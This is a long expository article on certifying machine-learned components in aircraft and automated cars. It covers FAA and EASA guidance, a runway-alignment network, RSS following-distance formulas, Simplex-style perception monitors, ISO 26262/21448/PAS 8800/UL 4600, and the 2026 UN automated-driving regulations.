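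In 2024 the FAA thought authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years. Until then, it handles projects one at a time through issue papers, which record the criteria for a particular aircraft or product, and encourages companies to start with less critical functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report the agency published in June 2026, assessed run-time assurance among other techniques and still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

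### A runway-alignment network at level A

In a second FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried the harder route of arguing for a network inside a level A function. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, for instance when the pilot is incapacitated. Most of the authors work for GE companies, and the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

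Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feed their own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The network calculates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. The flight management system combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. Losing the steering function or steering wrongly could be catastrophic, so the paper assigns level A to both the whole system and its perception units.

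The network in the study is tiny, with about 2,300 adjustable numbers. It passes a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels through layers of 16, 8 and 8 artificial neurons to produce two outputs. Its developers trained it on 179,327 images of one simulated runway, taken from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna.

Its error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 on test images from the morning, the afternoon and overcast weather, but 15.7 at night, even though the training data included night images. A version trained only on afternoon images scored 68.9 at night. The score adds squared errors in distance and angle, so it can't be converted to metres, but the differences show how strongly performance depends on the conditions in the training data.

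Paul and colleagues replace the missing trace through the code with an argument based on three "overarching properties". Intent means that the stated requirements capture what the users need. Correctness means that the product meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm. Each claim depends on premises that need their own evidence. One premise concerns the data used to check the network. Paul and colleagues want developers and checkers to use separate data, so that the network cannot be tuned to the data used to check it.

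Innocuity is the hardest property to demonstrate, because nobody can point to the parts of a network that go beyond its requirements. The paper therefore requires developers to identify and mitigate every failure condition. The input filter handles images unlike the training data, but not normal-looking images that the network gets wrong. According to the paper, requirements on the network alone cannot prevent such errors, so the flight management system must handle them by announcing a failure when all three measurements disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

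This check fails if all three networks make the same mistake, because their measurements then agree and the system gives no warning. Three copies of one network could easily all be misled by a painted line on a runway. Training the networks separately would not guarantee different errors, since Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs can make the same ones. The requirement also does not cover the case where two measurements are wrong but agree, and the third is correct.

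The delay before the announcement also matters. At ten cycles per second, an aircraft rolling at 36 m/s (70 knots) travels 36 metres before the announcement. With a heading error of two degrees, it drifts about 1.3 metres sideways over that distance. That may be tolerable, but at one cycle per second the drift would be nearly 13 metres, enough to take the aircraft off many runways. After the announcement, someone or something still has to steer. The paper considers a version with no human supervisor, which would need a fallback that can keep the aircraft straight without the cameras.

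The paper also concedes that it is hard to prove that engineers have found every failure condition. Its argument therefore has the same problem as a level A wrapper, although the paper claims no reduction in level. The argument does add a precise record of which errors remain for other equipment to catch.

### EASA's proposals

EASA is developing general rules for AI in aviation, but they are not yet in force. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, for a three-month consultation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as a response to the EU's AI Act.

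The proposal classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, and sets assurance requirements according to both that authority and the effect on safety. Its subjects include technical robustness, human oversight and the mitigation of safety risks. EASA told the trade press that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). Until then, a manufacturer cannot rely on the framework alone to justify a lower assurance level for a network in a particular aircraft.

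EASA sets out its technical thinking in non-binding concept papers. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of its main concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that reason from explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the opening chapters, reports two ideas that bear on monitors. For automation without a human supervisor, EASA would allow an independent system to do the supervising. EASA would also let an applicant lower a system's assurance level by one step by showing that the system made operations safer overall. This reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, could not take the level below a set floor and would need the approval of an EASA board. Because the reduction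 would be granted for a safety benefit rather than for a safeguard, EASA would also have to decide whether a manufacturer could combine it with the credit for a monitor.

EASA's public position on changes after approval is general. EASA (2026) warned in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates and to changes in data or operating context. It treated performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use) as parts of assurance. It also suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect worsening performance and shifts in the data once the system is in service. This kind of monitoring finds trends across a fleet over weeks or months and cannot replace a monitor that must act within a second.

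The same paper comes closest to excusing an AI system completely, but only for tools that approved organisations use in their work. Such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An engineer can take a week to check a tool's report, but an aircraft's monitor has to check each output as it arrives.

### When the learned component is the safety layer

Some of the most attractive uses of machine learning are in the safety layer itself, such as recognising an obstacle on the runway. But a monitor must meet level A to justify level C for the component it constrains, and the draft ARP6983 cannot support level A for a learned monitor. If a learned monitor reaches only level C, the function it constrains must still meet level A.

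A learned safety layer is more realistic when its task is narrow. Fenn and colleagues think engineers may be able to verify learned decision logic by mathematical proof if they can specify that logic precisely. A computer calculated the ACAS Xa table from an explicit model of encounters, and the table uses only five quantities. Its approval is therefore a poor precedent for a network that interprets camera images, although the FAA's roadmap describes the risk models in ACAS X as products of machine learning.

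A manufacturer can also add a learned monitor without taking credit for it. Every other component still meets the assurance level it would need without the monitor, and the monitor may catch additional dangers. Its developers must still assess false activations, particularly if it can move the controls, as MCAS could on the 737 MAX. Such a monitor is easier to update because no other component's lower assurance level depends on it.

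The EU AI Act's category of "safety component" is broader than the safety layer. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. An amendment has been in force since July 2026, and manufacturers must classify their components under the amended text. Under the 2024 definition, a learned monitor qualifies because of its purpose, however rarely it acts, and a network that steers the aircraft can qualify because its failure is dangerous. The network's manufacturer might argue that a strict monitor makes such failures harmless, but that argument holds only for failures the monitor covers.

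The classification affects aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that EASA and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. They do not include DALs or any equivalent of ARP4754's split between a function and its monitor, so how far a monitor can lower the requirements for a network still depends on aviation rules.

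## Learned driving software under a rule-based check

The car industry's ISO 26262 has no equivalent of aviation's level C minimum. It lets a carmaker split an ASIL D requirement into one part at D and another at QM, or ordinary quality management. In principle, a neural network could then choose the car's path under QM, while a small program of written rules has to meet the full ASIL D requirement. The best-known rules for such a program are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the supplier Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

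Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) was intended to support a safety claim that would survive software updates. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing by road tests that an automated car has only one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and even a one-line change to the planning software would mean starting the tests again. RSS limits how the car may move, whatever method the planner uses, so it can constrain a learned planner as well as a conventional one.

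The model turns five rules of careful driving into formulas. A driver must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. The driver must also take care where the view is limited, and avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

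Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time, and must then brake at b_min or harder. It has to expect the front car to brake at up to b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

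d = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres,

or 2.8 seconds of driving.

The proof that this gap is enough works by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap, and no collision can happen while the gap stays safe. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car may do anything for ρ seconds except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula makes the gap long enough for this response, so no collision happens during the dangerous period, and the same argument applies to the next one.

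When a car has several others around it, RSS calculates the required response to each one separately, and the car obeys the strictest. This works because every response limits the car's own acceleration, so two responses cannot conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the first car might have to accelerate and brake at once.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the lengthwise part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It also translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and derived monitors that measure how closely a simulated car follows the model.

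Both proofs depend on the chosen parameters. If the designers assume the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the minimum gap falls from 83 to 64 metres, but the proof no longer covers a front car that brakes at 8. If they allow for infinitely hard braking, the gap rises to 139 metres, the same as for a stationary object. On a wet road, where the rear car's guaranteed braking might be only 3 m/s², the gap would be about 125 metres, so the safety layer has to detect that the road is wet. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set these values, because they determine what every driver may assume about the others.

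### When the sensors overstate the gap

The formula requires a gap of 83 metres, but the car can compare this only with the gap its sensors measure. If perception overstates the distance by 20 metres, a true gap of just over 63 metres passes the check. In the worst case RSS allows for, the rear car then hits the stationary front car at about 45 km/h. A car that can brake harder than 4 m/s² may still stop in time, so a moderate error uses up spare braking capacity before it causes a collision. If perception misses the front car altogether, the program has no gap to check.

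The theorem still holds in all these cases, because it concerns the positions and speeds that the program receives, not whether they match the road. Mobileye's safety methodology likewise separates failures of perception (what is there, where it is and how fast it is moving) from failures of driving policy (what to do next), and RSS is a check on driving policy.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy for perception. They require that at least two independent sensing subsystems be able to detect any object, and they estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the combination. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours and the errors are independent, both would err in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But the errors may not be independent, because heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner together.

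### What three companies disclose

Mobileye now combines RSS with learned software. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built components, and its *Driving the physical AI evolution* lists a learned driving policy alongside mathematical safety models.

*Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) describes a slower layer that the company is also adding to interpret social situations on the road. The layer changes the planner's priorities, for example by making the car more willing to yield, but issues no steering or braking commands. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said that the layer is not safety-critical and so does not face the same hardware constraints. That is reasonable if the car remains safe when the layer's advice is wrong or missing. If the car comes to rely on the layer to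 slow down near a school, the layer becomes safety-critical, as happened with the torque requests that comfort functions send to an electronic throttle.

NVIDIA, which supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs two systems in parallel. One is an end-to-end network that turns sensor data directly into a path, and the other is a conventional stack of separately engineered modules. A component that NVIDIA calls a policy and safety evaluator decides which of the two the car follows. The evaluator is the monitor, and the conventional stack is the fallback. This fallback can keep driving where an emergency brake could only stop, but it is a large program and much harder to verify than a brake command.

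Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a large learned model that interprets the scene and proposes a path. A separate onboard validation layer checks the model's output before the car acts on it.

Neither description specifies the check's rules, how often the check misses a danger or intervenes unnecessarily, or how much it relies on the same perception as the learned driver. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether either check could support a lower grade for the network.

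No authority appears to have assessed either check separately. The US federal regulator does not approve vehicles in advance. Waymo needs state permits, but these cover its vehicles and service as a whole. The Mercedes system assists a driver who must keep watching the road, and a type approval would cover that whole system, not just the evaluator.

### Separate sensing or shared perception

Designers of car monitors face the same choice about perception as designers of aircraft monitors. A monitor with its own simple sensor and program does not share the network's mistakes, but it may be unable to tell a plastic bag from a rock, or a car in the next lane from one in its own. A monitor that uses the objects, lanes and speeds from the learned perception can apply detailed rules such as RSS, but it misses any pedestrian the network misses.

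The National Academies committee describes the same problem in a detector that decides whether a car is inside its operational design domain. A car might be allowed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. The detector can use satellite positioning to identify the motorway, but it may need computer vision to recognise fog. If the vision component is learned, its errors become errors in the detector.

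Novelty detectors, which warn when an object is unlike anything in the training data, have a related weakness. A network learns only the features its training task requires, so if a new kind of vehicle differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network's internal description of it looks ordinary and the detector gives no warning. Engineers can test the detector on held-back examples, but the committee points out that nobody can check before deployment whether those examples represent the new objects the system will encounter.

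### Perception Simplex: a monitor that detects only obstacles

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended the Simplex design, the forerunner of run-time assurance, from control to perception. They chose separate sensing and narrowed the monitor's task so that a simple program could do it. Their monitor locates solid obstacles that the car must not hit but does not identify them. They argue that avoiding a collision requires only the distance to an obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross.

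The monitor uses lidar, whose stacked laser beams sweep the surroundings. On flat ground, the points where neighbouring beams land form a nearly level line. When a beam hits an upright object, the line turns sharply upwards. The program calculates the angle between successive points and marks an obstacle if the angle changes by more than 10 degrees. Because this is ordinary geometry, the researchers could prove which obstacles the program must detect. In simplified form, the condition is

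y ≥ k·x + c

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and c are constants that depend on the lidar and the program. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be certain.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The laser beams must return from the first solid thing they hit. Haze can cut the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.
- At least one beam must reach the ground in front of the obstacle.
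- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 cm at 75 metres with the lidar in the main dataset.
- The obstacle must be stationary or moving away.

The car must also be slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. In the researchers' simulation, the car could brake at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, which they treated as 0.75 metres high. The highest safe speed was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. At that speed the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so the proof covers only about a fifth of the simulated lidar's 100-metre range. The designers gave up that much capability to get a monitor they could analyse. More laser beams would raise the highest safe speed.

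The researchers tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. These contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the main lidar to detect and posed a risk of collision. According to an automatic comparison, the program detected 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split into two boxes, and concluded that the program had missed nothing.

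That is a good result for such a simple program, but it cannot show that the failure rate is very low. Even if the 7,565 cases had been independent, a run with no misses could still occur with a miss rate of about one in 2,500. The cases were not independent, because the same vehicle appears in many successive frames. None of the scenes had fog or rain.

In the simulation, the researchers made the learned software miss a vehicle in the car's path. They ran 2,400 trials, varying the starting speed and distance and which parts of the system were active. The monitor did as well as an ideal system that braked fully from the first moment when the car was below the safe speed, but had more collisions than that system when the car was above it.

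The monitor brakes only if the learned software has failed to detect an obstacle. It does not check how the software responds to obstacles it has detected. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The monitor brakes until the software detects the deer, then releases the brake, even if the car then hits the animal. They accept this because hitting the deer may be better than a more serious crash with other vehicles, and the monitor cannot determine which is worse.

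This choice would have mattered in the Tempe crash. Bansal and colleagues list it among crashes caused by missed obstacles, but the NTSB's reconstruction shows that Uber's software had detected an object where Elaine Herzberg was and kept mispredicting its path. A monitor of this kind would therefore probably have stayed inactive. The proof also would not have covered her case, because it requires a stationary or receding obstacle and she was crossing the road.

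### Synergistic Simplex: letting the monitor use learned outputs

The monitor in Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may brake hard for a car parked safely to one side. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) proposes reducing such interventions by letting the two layers exchange information.

In one direction, the monitor sends the learned planner data on the obstacle it missed and requests a new path. The car follows the new path if it passes the check and brakes otherwise. This link leaves the guarantee intact because the monitor still verifies the final path.

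The other direction is more controversial, because the monitor uses an output of the learned software. The researchers represent the driving software as a network of functions, with arrows that show where faults can spread. Under this model, a monitor meant to catch errors in obstacle detection must not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, such as shared image processing, because one fault there could cause errors in both. It may use a function that has no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector, such as lane detection in their example.

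The paper compares outcomes when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Here f₁ is the probability that a lane error leads directly to a dangerous plan, f₂ is the probability that a missed obstacle leads to one if nothing intervenes, and f₃ is the probability that a lane error misleads the monitor. The last column uses the invented values f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

| Design | Probability of a dangerous plan if both functions fail | Example |
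|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.910 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.100 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.505 |

The researchers call the added risk marginal, but with these values it is fivefold. How much it matters depends on f₃ and on how often the two functions fail together. The researchers place double failures outside the guarantee of both designs, arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, just as a car with faulty brakes is. However, a lane error that would only make the car drift slightly could also cause the monitor to wrongly assign an obstacle ahead to the next lane.

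The paper's definition of independence is also weaker than the one safety engineers normally use. It rules out a path from one function to the other, but not a common cause. In the paper's test, one end-to-end network produced both the lane detection and the obstacle detection from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or an unfamiliar road surface might degrade both at once. Under the FAA's approach, the applicant would have to show that no such cause matters.

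The main experiments took place in the driving simulator CARLA, in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic. The researchers assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. They made the software miss an obstacle and ran each design ten times in each situation.

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned software alone crashed every time. Both monitored designs always stopped safely, so neither completed the route. When the obstacle was close by in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed. The learned software alone completed all ten runs, Perception Simplex one, and Synergistic Simplex seven. Synergistic Simplex completed more runs than Perception Simplex because its monitor responded to an obstacle in the next lane only by releasing the accelerator. It still stopped unnecessarily in the other three runs.

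The network in CARLA could not accept instructions to plan around an obstacle, so the researchers tested that link in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested both links together in one vehicle. The results support the idea that lane information reduces needless stops, but they come from small numbers of simple scenes and give little evidence about safety when lane detection is wrong.

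### False alarms and better fallbacks

Adding sensors to a monitor can make a car brake needlessly more often. At CES in January 2025, Mobileye CEO Amnon Shashua discussed a car whose camera, radar and lidar all cover the same view. If any one of them can trigger braking, unnecessary braking triples, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*.

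Suppose that in a given situation each of three sensors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm and the same chance of missing a real danger, and that their errors are independent. If any one sensor can trigger the brakes, the chance of a miss is one in a billion, but the chance of a false alarm is about three in a thousand. If two of the three must agree, both chances are about three in a million. Voting works for a yes-or-no decision such as braking, but not for steering, where three systems may propose three different paths.

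Mobileye's answer is a design it calls Primary, Guardian, Fallback. The primary system proposes a path, and the guardian checks whether it is safe. If the guardian rejects it, the car follows the fallback's path. No single failure is enough to cause a crash, because the guardian rejects a bad primary path, a mistaken rejection leads to a sound fallback path, and a bad fallback path does no harm while the primary is working. The argument again assumes that no two of the three fail for the same reason.

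A fallback that can steer also avoids some of the problems of braking. Stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. Needless braking can lead to a rear-end collision, and people in either car could be hurt even though RSS would normally hold the driver behind responsible.

Sometimes the car can act before an emergency develops. The National Academies committee gives the example of a vision system that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and approach carefully, which may let the system recognise the object. A monitor that can only switch between normal driving and full braking cannot do this.

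### Harms that no distance rule describes

RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident, which is a narrower goal than preventing every accident involving the car. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent the cars around it from hitting it, so RSS has to make assumptions about how other people will behave.

Some of these assumptions concern pedestrians. For a person standing on a residential street, one example in the RSS paper assumes a delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The person could then move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. A child who runs into the road and keeps running would violate these assumptions. In another example, a car approaching a green light may drive at normal speed while a pedestrian waits at red, although many human drivers would slow down if the pedestrian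 were looking at a phone. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible.

An automated car can keep every required distance and still cause harm by blocking an ambulance, driving into a street that the police have closed, or letting a passenger out beside a cycle lane. Designers can write a rule for each case they think of, but each new rule may need new perception, such as recognising a police officer's gestures, and that perception is likely to be learned. A monitor that covers more harms therefore tends to be less independent of the software it checks.

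### Three standards for errors without a malfunction

ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers errors that ISO 26262 leaves out. It addresses hazards that arise when a function works as built but is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Examples include a 20-metre error in the measured gap and braking for a shadow. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous. Developers try to find the unknown hazardous situations and reduce the risk from both hazardous groups until it is no longer unreasonable.

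The standard leaves open how much risk is reasonable. Driving Vision News reports that Mobileye classes failing to deal with a baby lying on the road as an unreasonable risk, and two flat tyres at once as a reasonable one. Both are very rare, so frequency alone does not explain the difference. Mobileye uses ISO 21448 for unreasonable risks it can foresee, and redundancy for rare errors it cannot predict or reproduce. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) acknowledge in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that how safe is safe enough remains unsettled.

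ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on learned components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. It asks developers to derive safety requirements for the component, justify the data used to train and test it, and build an argument that the remaining errors are acceptable in the vehicle. A monitor can be part of that argument.

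UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the whole automated vehicle. It requires a safety case. The National Academies committee explains that each claim in a safety case is supported by evidence and logical reasoning. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance. It is the best suited of the three to harms such as a blocked ambulance, because the developer has to argue that the vehicle's behaviour as a whole is safe.

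All three documents are voluntary in themselves and, unlike aviation's guidance, none specifies how much credit a monitor can receive. A carmaker that wants credit for its monitor has to argue for it case by case, and the argument has to address the monitor's own perception errors.

### Foundation models behind a verified controller

Researchers now want to apply the same design to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that can interpret images and language and propose actions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out an agenda for this. The foundation model helps with planning and interpreting the scene, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler, verified controller. A milder mechanism, called a shield, can block or modify a single action without replacing the controller.

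The agenda depends on a symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects, their positions and their relationships. Engineers can write rules about a pedestrian two metres from the kerb, but not about the raw numbers inside a network. Learned perception fills in the list, however, and Zheng and colleagues warn that if the list omits a pedestrian, all later reasoning may be formally correct but based on a false description of the world. They propose that each entry include its source, its uncertainty and the conditions in which it is valid. This would help a monitor flag doubtful entries, but it would not reveal missing ones.

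They identify four gaps:

- Safety requirements are scattered across laws, manuals and expert judgement, and someone has to turn phrases such as "maintain a safe distance" into rules that a computer can check.
- There is no general way to show that the symbolic description matches the physical world.
- Nobody has a sound method for combining proofs, test statistics and records from operation into one claim about the whole vehicle. A threshold that engineers choose from tests, for example, does not become a guarantee because a verified monitor uses it.
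- Certification still relies on a snapshot taken before deployment, although models and their surroundings keep changing.

The last gap determines how much work developers must repeat after an update. Zheng and colleagues want developers to write a contract for each component, stating its assumptions about inputs and its guarantees about outputs. If a new foundation model fulfils the old contract, the developers would repeat only the work that depends on the parts that changed. A throttle monitor's contract can be a limit on torque, but a perception model's would have to include a guarantee about how rarely the model overlooks a person under fully specified conditions. Zheng and colleagues list the theory needed to combine such guarantees among the open problems. They recommend starting with tasks whose results a separate program can check, such as translating code, and regard full verification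 of a general-purpose model as a distant goal.

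## The 2026 UN rules on automated driving: approving the whole system and its updates

Under voluntary standards, a carmaker decides for itself how far a safety monitor can relax the requirements on the system it monitors. In June 2026 governments agreed on rules that would have an authority review the carmaker's reasoning. The rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and cover systems that perform the entire driving task. They require an authority to assess the complete automated driving system, with any safety layer inside it counting as one part of the manufacturer's evidence.

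### Two instruments for two legal systems

UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement based on type approval. An authority in one country approves a vehicle type with regard to its automated driving system, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers.

Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has the same technical content as Regulation 185 but does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member country is expected to start incorporating all or part of GTR 26 into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so must explain why to the World Forum in writing.

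Twelve members, including the United States, China and the European Union, established the GTR by consensus on 24 June 2026, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. China had told an earlier meeting that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

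Under mutual recognition, other countries rely heavily on the authority that first grants an approval. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British delegate answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This reliance matters little when an approval is based on a braking test with a fixed result, but more when it is based on someone's judgement of a long argument.

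### Evidence in place of a pass mark

Japan's delegate told the World Forum in March 2026 that the new rules depend more on management systems, safety cases and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The performance requirements are correspondingly general. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Under the draft GTR, its driving behaviour also "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that nobody has defined how to measure a competent and careful driver. It also argued that obscured sensors, stopping distances and unpredictable road users make the ban on causing collisions unachievable. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety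 has a similar aim, but it uses formulas to determine which driver caused a collision. The UN rules leave the manufacturer to explain how it applies the comparison with a human driver.

A manufacturer must first have a safety management system, meaning its procedures for managing safety from development until the vehicles leave service. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of the draft by the American law firm Sidley, the system includes periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company.

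The manufacturer must also write a safety case for each automated driving feature, so a motorway feature and a city feature in the same car would each need one. Each safety case describes the feature's operational design domain, including geographic limits, road types, speeds, weather and lighting, and argues from evidence that the remaining risk within that domain is acceptable.

Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show that their simulations are credible. The Alliance complained that the draft even covered the qualifications of the people who run the simulations. The authority can audit this work and run its own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let assessors choose test scenarios based on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in its safety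 case. The tests could take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. An assessor could therefore test a manufacturer's claim that its monitor brakes when the planner overlooks a stopped lorry.

SAE International proposed an explanation of how collisions during testing should affect approval. The manufacturer would analyse the root cause of each collision. If the automated driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would receive approval only after showing how it had corrected the problem in the final version.

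After approval, manufacturers must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, report significant ones within a short time and describe wider trends periodically. An onboard recorder stores safety-related data, which must include images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it under late amendments to the GTR, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. In Tempe, the radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, so such a recording would have covered the whole period from detection to impact.

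### No separate grade for the safety layer

The safety case must show that the system can perform the entire driving task, according to the summary of the GTR proposal on GlobalAutoRegs. Neither that summary nor the accounts by NHTSA and Sidley mention a separate approval, grade or credit for a safety layer. Sidley notes that the GTR does not mandate a specific technology. A manufacturer may put a rule-based check around a neural network, run two networks against each other, or do neither.

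A safety layer can still support much of the manufacturer's safety argument. The manufacturer can claim that the layer stops a certain class of dangerous commands and support the claim with proofs, tests and an ASIL split under ISO 26262. Aviation guidance allows level C for a function behind a level A monitor, but the UN rules set no fixed reduction of this kind, so an assessor under Regulation 185 has to decide case by case how much weaker the evidence about the planner may be.

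The official guidance document explains the requirements without adding any. Its drafters submitted a version to the World Forum's November 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and planned for adoption in March 2027. The summaries of the guidance cover fallback in more detail than architecture, for which they mention only the manufacturer's system description and safety concept.

The rules divide features into two types. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that ADSF-1 features need a fallback user, a person who takes over when asked, and ADSF-2 features do not. When a feature cannot continue and nobody takes over, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition". Canada has proposed listing examples of where the vehicle may then stop: in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot.

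An annex to the GTR mentions a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² alongside this fallback. A car braking at that rate from 30 m/s takes 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres to stop. It has to stay in its lane throughout, and reaching the shoulder takes longer. The fallback therefore needs working perception, and if it uses the perception that has just failed, it is not independent. Requiring the system to reach a safe state does not by itself ensure that a separate component can do so.

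The guidance also has to define when a fallback has failed. In July 2026 the drafters settled on an example in which the system does not reach a safe state in the way the safety case describes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they removed text about the choice of stopping place and postponed the question of a stop that contributes to a collision. If a car stopped in a tunnel, as its safety case allows, and a lorry hit it from behind, the fallback would not count as a failure under that example alone.

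Handing control to a person raises the same problem of priority that Uber and Volvo had with braking. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the system reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and that it could increase its control again if this led to an unsafe response. For those few seconds the software would be a safety layer over a human driver, as MCAS was on the 737 MAX, and the manufacturer would need evidence that it does not override a driver who is acting correctly.

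Britain found a more basic problem in Regulation 185. Some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Two authorities could therefore assess the same fallback differently, and Britain asks in its paper whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

### How Regulation 156 handles an update

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for vehicles generally. It approves the manufacturer's process for making updates and leaves most decisions about individual updates to that process:

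1. An authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system and certifies it.
2. For each update, the manufacturer identifies the approved systems that the new software affects, assesses whether they will still comply, and records its reasoning.
3. If the update affects compliance or makes the approval documents inaccurate, the manufacturer takes it to the authority. The authority may accept the change, ask for more tests, extend the approval or require a new one.
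4. If the update leads to an extension or a new approval, the manufacturer changes the software identification number.
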